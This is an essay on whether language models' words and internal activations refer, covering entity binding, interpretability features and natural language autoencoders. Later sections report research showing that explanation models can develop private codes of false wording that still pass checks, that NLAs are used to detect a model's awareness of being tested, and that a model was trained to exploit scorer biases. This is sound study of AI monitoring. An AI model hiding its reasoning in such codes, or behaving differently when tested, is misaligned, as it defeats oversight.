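In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue from the example of a speaker who knows almost nothing about the person he names. Luke, a student, knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence, which mistakenly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano, whereas a trail left by ants that happened to have the same shape wouldn't be about anyone. Luke has never met Peano and knows nothing that would distinguish him from Gödel. But on the causal account of names, Luke's word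 refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A language model trained on the same sentence may be in Luke's position. Its training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and the words have that history whether or not the model can access it. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider it crucial whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, a question they leave open. Membership might require an intention to use a name as others do. They reply that if this means consciously thinking about the community, young children don't qualify either. If an implicit tendency to follow the community's usage is enough, models might qualify.

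They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to communicate through a screen of text. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy has a mind, so someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness can accept that Izzy refers and deny that a model does. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models aren't part of our community, but that their words still refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

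If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's "Elena Ruiz" refers to the woman the reporter interviewed. But suppose the reporter had interviewed both women and published the same sentence twice, once about each. The model's use of the name would then come from both. When a person uses a shared name, we ask which bearer they had in mind. To answer this for a model, we would need to find an internal state in it that is about one woman and not the other.

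Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only whether a model's words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Words can refer even if nothing inside the system that produces them does, as when a printing press prints people's names. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that a model's activations refer to objects and can be true or false. They argue that the activations meet the main conditions in several theories of representation, including carrying information, affecting the output and arising from a process of selection. Much of their evidence concerns colours, directions and the positions of pieces on a board, so it supports content about properties better than it supports reference to a particular person.

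### Selection for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) also start from internal states. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding" a representation. Four connect it to other representations, such as sensory ones, other words, other speakers' representations or a database. The fifth, "referential grounding", connects it to the thing it is about. For this, they require that the state carry information about the thing, and that evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

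The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such a chain. This gives a reason to think that the activation refers to the baker who was interviewed rather than to her namesake. If the interviewed woman had kept goats, the article would have mentioned them and training would have produced a different activation, whereas goats kept by her namesake would have made no difference to the model. Like a photograph of one twin, the activation matches both women but depends on only one of them.

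Selection is harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to fine-tuning, further training in which judges reward true answers and not just likely ones. Internal states that help produce true answers persist because they carry information about the world.

They suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone can select for such states in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is the Othello networks.

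Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is too marginal a change to give a model content it lacked, because models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive outputs without any.

This seems right, but the case of Elena Ruiz raises another difficulty. The judges probably never saw an answer about her, so nobody selected the activation for carrying information about her. A defender of the account could reply that fine-tuning selects a general mechanism for retrieving what people have written about the bearer of a name. The activation would then get its function from that mechanism, just as a camera's function is to record whatever is in front of it, including things its designers never saw. Without a step like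 this, the account would cover famous people whom the judges asked about and exclude almost everyone else.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, receives pictures, but its training rewards only correct matches. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot. Nobody trains the model on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body adds nothing to the content of the model's states. In their 2026 post, they contrast these systems with newer ones such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success. Such training could select states because they track the objects a robot handles.

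They compare a model's states to cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges but have no concept of an edge. So the activation could be about the interviewed baker even if the model itself could not think about her.

### Identical models with different histories

On this account, the content of a model's states depends on the model's past. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the consequence that if an untrained model happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, its states would have no content.

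Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds it absurd that two identical models could differ in whether they refer to anything. The account seems to imply that they could, if fine-tuning leaves a model unchanged because it was already as good as it could be. People also copy models all the time, and Søgaard worries that, because of how they were made, some copies would have content and others would not.

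Ordinary copying seems to be a smaller problem. A reprint of a map of Toledo is still a map of Toledo, and a copy of a trained model likewise gets its weights from the original's training. A model that training leaves unchanged is more troubling, because if we say that training selects a state by testing it and keeping it, then a day of training that alters no weights could give the model's states content that they lacked in the morning.

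However, Søgaard's own view also allows identical models to differ in whom their names refer to. He thinks that a model's internal structure naturally fixes concepts such as colours, while chains of communication more naturally fix proper names. If the reporter had interviewed the namesake instead, the article would have been identical and the same training would have produced the same model, but the name in its output would have referred to a different woman.

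Internalists, who think content depends only on what is inside a system, may conclude that the model doesn't represent either woman in particular. Chalmers (2025) offers a compromise in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, holding that mental states have both "wide" content, which depends on the environment, and "narrow" content, which doesn't. The narrow content of a thought about water might be roughly "the clear liquid around here", and the narrow content of the activation might be "the baker called Elena Ruiz". Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpreting AI systems.

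It is enough to predict what the model will write, which is the same whichever woman the reporter met, but not to decide whether the model is right. If the interviewed woman gives up her bees and her namesake doesn't, "Elena Ruiz keeps bees" is false of the interviewed woman but true of her namesake.

Other critics doubt that Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions are enough for content of any kind. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant notion but considers the problem unsolved. One reader of the 2026 post argued that causal links can't make one thing be about another, since a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This objection doesn't address Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because they don't claim that models understand.

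Another reader gave the better example of simple industrial controllers. Engineers tune these until their internal states guide them successfully, which looks like the selection that is supposed to give a model's states content. One could accept that such controllers have very simple content, as Chalmers does for thermostats. In that case, a system needs very little to have content, and the interesting question is whether a model has states that keep track of one individual as what it is told about that individual changes.

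### Features for one bridge

Researchers have found parts of activations that respond to particular individuals. Chalmers describes the best-known example, a 2024 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reproduce another network's activations after passing them through a middle layer in which almost every number is zero. The largest had 34 million units in that layer, about 100 of which were active at a time. One unit responded mostly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction in the model's activations, the model wrote about the bridge constantly. Another unit corresponded to the scientist Rosalind Franklin, and just over half of London's boroughs had their own units.

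These units show that a model can separate one individual from others, but not that it refers to that individual. Other bridges sometimes activated the bridge unit, and a picture of a perfect replica presumably would too. Recognising the bridge is like recognising Ana in a portrait that looks just as much like her twin. The method couldn't separate the two bakers at all, because an autoencoder's only input is activations and the two women's names produce the same activation.

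Failing to find a unit for a particular person is also weak evidence that the model has no state for that person. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the number and granularity of the features researchers find depend on how they set up the autoencoder.

Editing experiments provide a stricter test, because a change in what a model represents about a thing should show up however we ask about it. Chalmers discusses a 2022 study in which researchers edited a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's travel advice, which was now to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed what follows from the tower's name, rather than a single record about the tower that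 the model could reach from either the tower's name or Rome.

### Swapping Alice and Bob

A model also has to keep track of individuals that it meets for the first time in a prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model needs more than features for two people and two countries. It also needs something that puts Bob with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a vector to each name and each country to show which pair it belongs to:

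activation for a person = name vector + b(k)

activation for a country = country vector + c(k)

Here k, called a binding ID, is 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. When someone asks about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same ID as Bob.

They tested this on a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference c(1) − c(0) by averaging over many prompts. They then added this difference to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second, which should swap the countries' IDs. If the proposal is right, the model should put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same with the people's IDs, and then with both sets of IDs at once. Swapping both sets should restore the original pairs.

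| IDs swapped | Answers about the first person that fit the prompt | Answers about the second person that fit the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

When they used random vectors as a control, at least 97 per cent of the answers still fit the prompt.

The experiment shows that the model uses the IDs, but we can describe the effect of swapping them in two ways. The activation at "Alice" may still be about Alice and now ascribe the wrong home to her, or it may now be about the person in Thailand and have the wrong name attached. A map with the label "Cathedral" where the Alcázar stands is ambiguous in the same way, and we resolve that ambiguity by asking what the surveyor measured. We can't do the same for the activation, because Alice and Bob are only names in a test, not real people.

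This suggests that the IDs just keep track of items in the prompt. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) supports this reading. It found that part of the activation mainly encodes the order in which people and things appear in the prompt, and that changing this part changes which ones the model pairs together. "Second in the prompt" describes a position in a text, whether the person mentioned there is real or invented.

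However, bookkeeping may be part of how a model refers. Suppose a friend of both bakers types, "Elena Ruiz has moved to Paris. The other Elena Ruiz has moved to Bangkok." If Feng and Steinhardt's formula applies here, both names have the same name vector, and only their IDs differ. The IDs would distinguish the two women inside the model, and the friend's use of the names would determine which woman each ID goes with. Similarly, an index in Andonovski's theory of memory can stand for an event because of how the file began, even though the index doesn't describe the event.

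Later studies have found that binding involves more than a single ID. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by position fails as a prompt introduces more groups of entities, and describes two other mechanisms. A "lexical" mechanism finds the group that contains the name in the question. It couldn't tell the two bakers apart, since both groups contain "Elena Ruiz". A "reflexive" mechanism uses a pointer from an entity to itself. This helps with a question such as "Who lives in Thailand?", because "Bob" comes before "Thailand" in the prompt and the activation at "Bob" can't depend on later words.

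*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) studies how attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention layers, help models retrieve one entity or several. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how models keep track of which object is in which box. It finds that some heads carry the box's identity forward, while others read out what the model has bound to that box. The route varies between models, so perhaps no single part of an activation always serves as an ID.

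*Context Is King* (2026) separates identifying a thing from binding facts to it. Suppose a model is told that Friday comes straight after Monday and Sunday straight after Tuesday, and is then asked what comes after Monday. If researchers replace the activation at "Monday" with the one for "Tuesday", a model that follows the prompt's order should answer "Sunday". The study found that these substitutions do change the answer to fit the prompt's order. It also found signs that earlier layers encode which item a word stands for and later layers bind that item to its place in the order. For this second finding, it compared only two layers, so it doesn't show exactly where the change happens. But the two stages resemble picking something out and then ascribing a property to it.

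### From features to whole propositions

Chalmers argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing more than which concepts are active in it. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A list of active features, like a list of names, is neither true nor false. He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal for researchers: a running record of the propositions a system represents and whether it treats each one as a fact, a goal or something else.

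Binding may connect features into propositions. Chalmers describes a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues that used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to determine which names and countries the model had bound together. From the results they could read off propositions such as

LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

The model's activations represent Greg, Italy and the link between them, but it is less clear that they represent the relation "lives in". In a small invented world where people's only connection to countries is living in them, a researcher can assume the link means "lives in" without finding that relation in the activations. But if Greg was born in Peru, lives in Italy and hates Norway, knowing that he is linked to all three countries isn't enough to tell which relation he has to each.

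A model could solve this by marking each thing's role. In a filler-role structure, "Italy" would be a filler and "the country where Greg lives" would be its role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested whether such a structure affects a model's behaviour. The study built replacement activations from estimated fillers and roles, and these had nearly the same effects in OLMo-2-13B as activations swapped in from another prompt. This is better evidence for something like predication than a list of pairs would be, because the same filler can contribute to different propositions by taking different roles.

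Even a complete proposition doesn't specify how the model is treating it. Chalmers points out that a system can suppose something to see what follows, without representing it as a fact. Most current methods reveal little about whether a model is supposing a proposition or representing it as a fact, which matters whenever a prompt contains a story.

### Whether an activation has a target

Greenberg separates a picture's content from its target, the situation we check it against. He doesn't apply this distinction to activations. If it does apply to them, two activations should be able to have the same content but different targets.

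Suppose one prompt is "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. That is how the novel begins," and another is "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. That is what the pupil wrote in the history exam." In most models that generate text, the activations throughout the first sentence are identical in the two prompts, as they were at "fish" in Klein's example. If these activations have content, they presumably represent Napoleon as having won at Waterloo. That is accurate when checked against the novel but not against history, and nothing in the activations determines which of the two we should check it against.

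After the model reads the second sentence, its later activations might represent that Napoleon won in the novel. A critic could say that this only adds "in the novel" to the content, so no separate target is needed. Researchers could test this with a longer story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo, moves to London and dies in 1840. They would look for a direction that distinguishes prompts about stories from prompts about facts, then shift the activation along it while leaving Napoleon's bindings unchanged. If the model switched from the story's answers to the historical ones on all three points at once, this would suggest that it keeps the target separate from the content. If the researchers had to edit each point separately, "in the novel" would look more like part of each proposition.

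A target also differs from an attitude such as supposing. A reader can believe that Napoleon wins in the novel, and a historian can suppose that he won in reality. Both are thinking of Napoleon's victory, but they differ in their attitude to it and in what would make them right.

The target of a drawing depends on what the artist set out to draw, while a model's target seems to depend largely on what the user asks and what the developers rewarded. Judges who reward true answers make the actual world the target, but they would presumably also reward a model for sticking to the plot when a user wants to discuss a novel. Even if an activation has content without anyone interpreting it, people may still have to supply the standard for judging it.

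The target can also differ from the source of what a model has learned about a person. Suppose another woman has the same name as the interviewed baker, and her neighbour asks the model, "Does Elena Ruiz next door keep bees?" The name in the question refers to the woman next door, but the model's information comes from an article about the baker. The activation now has two sources, like a portrait that the painter means to be of Ana while Inés sits for it. One could say that the activation is about the woman next door and ascribes the baker's hobby to her. The model's "yes" is true only because both women happen to keep bees. If the reporter had interviewed a baker who kept goats instead, the model might have answered that the woman next door kept goats.

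## Translating activations into words and between networks

Probes could recover propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) because researchers already knew which relation to look for. If researchers could translate a whole activation into ordinary English, they could read what it represents without guessing first. As with a map or picture, the translation might not rule out all the possibilities the original did, might not be about the same individuals, or might make conclusions harder to draw. It would also be harder to check than a translation of a map or picture, because nobody can read the original activation.

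### A round trip through English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, or NLA, checks a translation by translating it back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers run some text through the language model they want to study, the target model, and record the activation h at one token in one layer.
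2. A second model, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt in which h replaces the vector for one of the tokens. It writes an explanation z, which consists of four or five short snippets of text.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, gets only z and computes an activation ĥ.
4. Training changes the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a better reconstruction more likely.

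The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, but a plain copy produces nonsense when it gets a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many text snippets, instructing it to say what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. A penalty during later training keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. Some early runs without the summaries drifted into garbled text even as their scores rose, so the readable English comes from the training on summaries and the penalty rather than from the goal of reconstruction.

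The score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

This score has the same form as the R² used for probes of latitude. After learning from the summaries, NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. An NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 processors.

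### What the score leaves out

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), the average activation is (0, 0), and the reconstructor returns (3, 2). The squared error is (4 − 2)² = 4 and the squared length of the activation is 3² + 4² = 25, so the score is

1 − 4/25 = 0.84

If the next layer only checks whether the second number is greater than 3, the original passes and the reconstruction fails, so the translation has lost everything the network would have used. A reconstruction of (0, 4) would score only 1 − 9/25 = 0.64 but would pass. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and the part a later layer uses may account for very little of its squared length.

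A perfect score would not guarantee that the explanation translates the content of h either. If the verbaliser listed the numbers in h, the reconstructor could copy them and score 1, but a reader would learn nothing about what h represents. The list would describe the vehicle, like the sentence that gives the colour of every pixel in a photograph. NLA explanations are under 500 tokens, which is too short to list all the numbers.

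The verbaliser could also quote the input. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one under study, so it can recompute much of an activation from the text that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a version that takes activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest exact quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Much of the score was available from a short quotation, since a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

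### Checking the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims in the explanations with the text the target model had read. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations for several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

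Deleting a single true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, but the results were too noisy to identify false claims reliably from the score. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, says that the company reads explanations for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

It is harder to check what an explanation says about the model's own processing, because the text doesn't settle it. Editing an explanation provides one test. When Opus 4.6 reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it usually completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

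Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

where AR is the reconstructor. Adding a multiple of Δ to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

This may show only that Δ makes words about mice more likely. In a better test, the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and adding the resulting Δ made odd answers much more common, although the edit added no odd numbers to the explanations.

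Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation is causally connected to the choice of number. They point out that the activation could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, and that the model's answers would change in the same way in each case.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's use of NLAs to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. NLA explanations mention tests more often when the model is in a test than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers rewrite the test to be more realistic. This suggests that the activations differ between tests and ordinary use. But an activation that represented only artificial phrasing would give the same results, so the experiment doesn't show that "this is a test" is the right translation.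 The disjunction problem therefore applies to the sentence that translates the activation as well as to the activation itself.

### False sentences that rebuild the activation

An explanation can also be false and still lead to a good reconstruction, if the verbaliser and the reconstructor share a private code. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the guest is complaining" when the activation comes from a compliment, and "the guest is giving a compliment" when it comes from a complaint. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it rebuilds each activation as accurately as it would from a true explanation, but a human who takes the sentences literally would be wrong every time.

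Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let AV be the verbaliser and let σ be any rule that swaps texts one for one. If we apply σ to everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor undo σ before it starts, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that the function on the right runs first. The round trip gives the same result, so the score is the same, but the words now have different meanings for anyone who reads them as English. The proof shows that such codes are possible, not that training produces them.

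In small artificial settings, training does produce private codes between a verbaliser, which puts activations into words, and a reconstructor, which recovers the activations from those words. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto 2026) used stories made from a template, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed false wordings on which the reconstruction depended. Dingeto then substituted a reconstructor that had never been trained with that verbaliser. The share of false wordings that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true statements remained important, so the false wordings were a code private to the original pair.

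Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in Anthropic's NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so the information did not depend on odd spellings or a particular word order. But this test might miss a code like the one for complaints, because a paraphrase of "the guest is complaining" still says that the guest is complaining. Dingeto's test, which uses an independent reconstructor, would be more likely to catch it.

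An explanation can be false and still score well without using a code. Dingeto also took a public NLA for Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced claims in its explanations with false ones. Only about 2 per cent of 1,517 changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This probably underestimates how many claims matter, since the method also missed most cases of a topic that Dingeto knew the activation encoded. But paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to reflect the general topic more than the details. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the gist, which suggests that many of the details weren't in the activation.

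Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an NLA started out producing implausible explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but judges found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the standard NLA's.

Šekrst and Geld explain such results by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing what it does. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that it is the model's decision to make bad news sound milder. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second claim could be false without affecting the score. They compare this with Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning. The length of a stick in Paris once fixed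 what "one metre" referred to, but "one metre" does not mean "the length of that stick".

Denamganaï tested how well an NLA's explanations identify and describe activations. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true statement about the conversation and then edited it into similar false ones, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Another model had to pick out the true statement using only the NLA's explanation. On a scale where 0 per cent is the result with explanations from the wrong conversations and 100 per cent is a perfect result, it scored 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100 per cent. Explanations were much better at showing which of several conversations a statement came from, but they kept few of the details that distinguished a true statement from a similar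 false one.

### Whether a description adds anything to the text

Even a true explanation may describe only the text the target model has read, which researchers already have. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's processing of a prompt, usually without extra training. The other, LIT, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers now call such models activation oracles and train them on activations for which they know the right answers, for example because they wrote the instructions the target model was following.

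Li and colleagues began with questions from earlier studies, such as what currency a country uses. They gave one copy of Llama-3.1-8B the target model's activations and another copy only the original text. LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64 per cent, and Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model beat both methods. In another test, they trained a model to recover the input text from the activations and then answered the questions from the recovered text. This worked about as well as LIT on most tasks. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a description conveys anything beyond the input.

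They then made up people for a target model to learn about. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted stereotypes associated with the name. In another, Li and colleagues shuffled these facts among the people, and in a third, the names and the facts were both pure fantasy. The models that read the activations had not seen any of this material. For the person's country, they gave the right answer this often:

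| Facts the target model learned | Text alone | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's describing model apparently based its answers on the name rather than the activations. Its score fell from 72 per cent to 3 per cent when the name no longer suggested the answer. Even with activations from a target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones.

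The zeros are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the fantasy facts, but a model can store a fact in its weights without that fact being present in the activation being read. In another experiment, only the describing model had learned the facts, so a faithful translation could not have reported them. LIT still gave the describing model's answer between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have matched by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

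An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, so both models begin with the same knowledge. This prevents the mismatch but makes it harder to tell where a statement in an explanation came from. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up Oxford study of biases in the systems that score AI answers, and then trained it to exploit those biases. NLA explanations of its activations sometimes named the study, although the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it. The name might have come from the verbaliser's weights. But explanations from NLAs for a later layer of the same model did not mention the scoring systems, though they often mentioned particular biases. This suggests that the activations influenced the explanations to some extent, because the verbaliser's knowledge should have been much the same for both layers.

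Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. NLAs receive no question, so when one produces an explanation describing the user as Russian, nobody has suggested that.

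Denamganaï proves that an explanation can't contain more information than the text about anything the text settles. But it can, in Larkin and Simon's terms, make some conclusions easier to draw. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone, so the text already contained the information.

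Explanations could add the most where the text doesn't settle the answer, such as whether a misleading hint in the prompt caused a model's mistake. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Judges recovered little of this information, whether they read the explanations or an activation oracle's answers.

### Rewarding true descriptions

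If reconstruction doesn't reward true statements, training could reward them directly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method called AVPO. It trains a model, the inverter, to recover the source text from a single activation without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text, so researchers can see whether a mistake was already in that text or was made when answering.

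The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts word by word. It then writes eight versions of each text, and the method scores each one by

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures whether another model can use the recovered text to answer a question about the gist, D measures whether it can answer one about a detail, and A measures how well the names and numbers match those in the source. Further training makes high-scoring versions more likely than low-scoring ones. If the source says that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony in 2002, "an award ceremony was held" loses points for omitting the host and year, and a version that names another host loses points for inventing that detail.

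AVPO beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist and 9.3 points on questions about details. Zhao and colleagues also tested AVPO on 250 one-sentence summaries of medical cases, a kind of text it had not been trained on.

| | Three earlier methods | AVPO before reward training | AVPO after reward training | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a patient's name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
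| Gave the correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Age correct within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Sex correct | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |

Invented names had already become far less common before the reward training. The drop seems to come from recovering a text instead of answering a direct question about the patient's name. AVPO rarely gave the correct name either, so it mostly left the name out. After the reward training, it identified a patient's sex no better than a model with no information about the patient. It also repeated itself more. When it used a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to read that model's activations, the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent.

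Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Doing this throughout training made false claims less common because the explanations became vaguer. For a passage about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, an ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The explanation from an NLA trained with the reward throughout was true but much less specific, describing only an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only in a short final stage made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness.

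Both methods evaluate a description by whether it is true of the source text. This is the wrong standard if the activation misrepresents the text. If a model misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb, as in Harding's example, a faithful translation of its activation would repeat the mistake, just as a faithful Spanish translation of a false English sentence is false. Rewarding truth about the text would train the describing model to output "noun", which would hide the mistake a researcher most wants to find. To reward faithful translation, researchers would need to know what the activation represents, for instance from Harding's test of whether correcting the activation repairs the model's answer.

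### From one network to another

One can also translate activations between networks without putting them into words. Two language models may represent the same sentence with different lists of numbers, even of different lengths, but the relations among their activations may still be similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as AI models improve, their representations become more alike because they all approximate the structure of the same reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that a single realm of Ideas lies behind the things we perceive.

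Their evidence, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains, comes from comparing similarities. Researchers give two models the same inputs and calculate how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs. With activations f(x) and g(x), one simple way is to compare the tables

K_f(x, y) = f(x)·f(y) and K_g(x, y) = g(x)·g(y)

Two models are aligned if their tables tend to have high and low entries for the same pairs. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as models got larger and better, including between image models and text models.

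Gröger and colleagues questioned part of this evidence in 2026. They proved that larger models look more similar by chance, and many of the reported effects disappeared when they corrected for this. Some alignment on local, task-relevant structure remained.

A table of similarities is like the clerk's list of distances, which was about those ten towns only because the clerk had copied their names. When researchers compare two models, they supply the equivalent of the names by giving both models the same inputs and recording which activation goes with which.

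In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that a method called vec2vec can sometimes learn to translate between two models' embeddings, which are vectors that stand for whole texts, without any examples of the same text in both. It relies on the overall shape of the two sets of embeddings, and on the requirement that translating a vector there and back should return it roughly to where it started. This works only if the shape is irregular enough. If the two models contained only the twelve months, evenly spaced around a circle, one circle would fit onto the other in 24 ways (twelve rotations and their mirror images), and only one of these would match every month with itself.

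*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that even a perfect match between two models' activations would not settle what they represent, because Fodor's disjunction problem applies to both models. If an activation in one model occurs for both horses and cows at night, it is unclear whether it represents only horses or the broader category "horses or cows at night", and a matching activation in the other model may be just as ambiguous. The paper concludes that the evidence supports the weaker hypothesis that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. It recommends finding out what later parts of each network do with an activation and how this contributes to success at particular tasks.

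Unpaired translation is just as impressive despite the objection. If someone can use a translated embedding to find out what a private document is about, the translation has preserved important information, whatever gives the embedding its content. But the case of the two bakers shows that matching geometry can leave out reference. Two models trained on identically worded articles, one about each woman, would be exactly alike, so every activation would translate perfectly into itself. If causal history determines reference, the two activations for "Elena Ruiz" would still be about different women.

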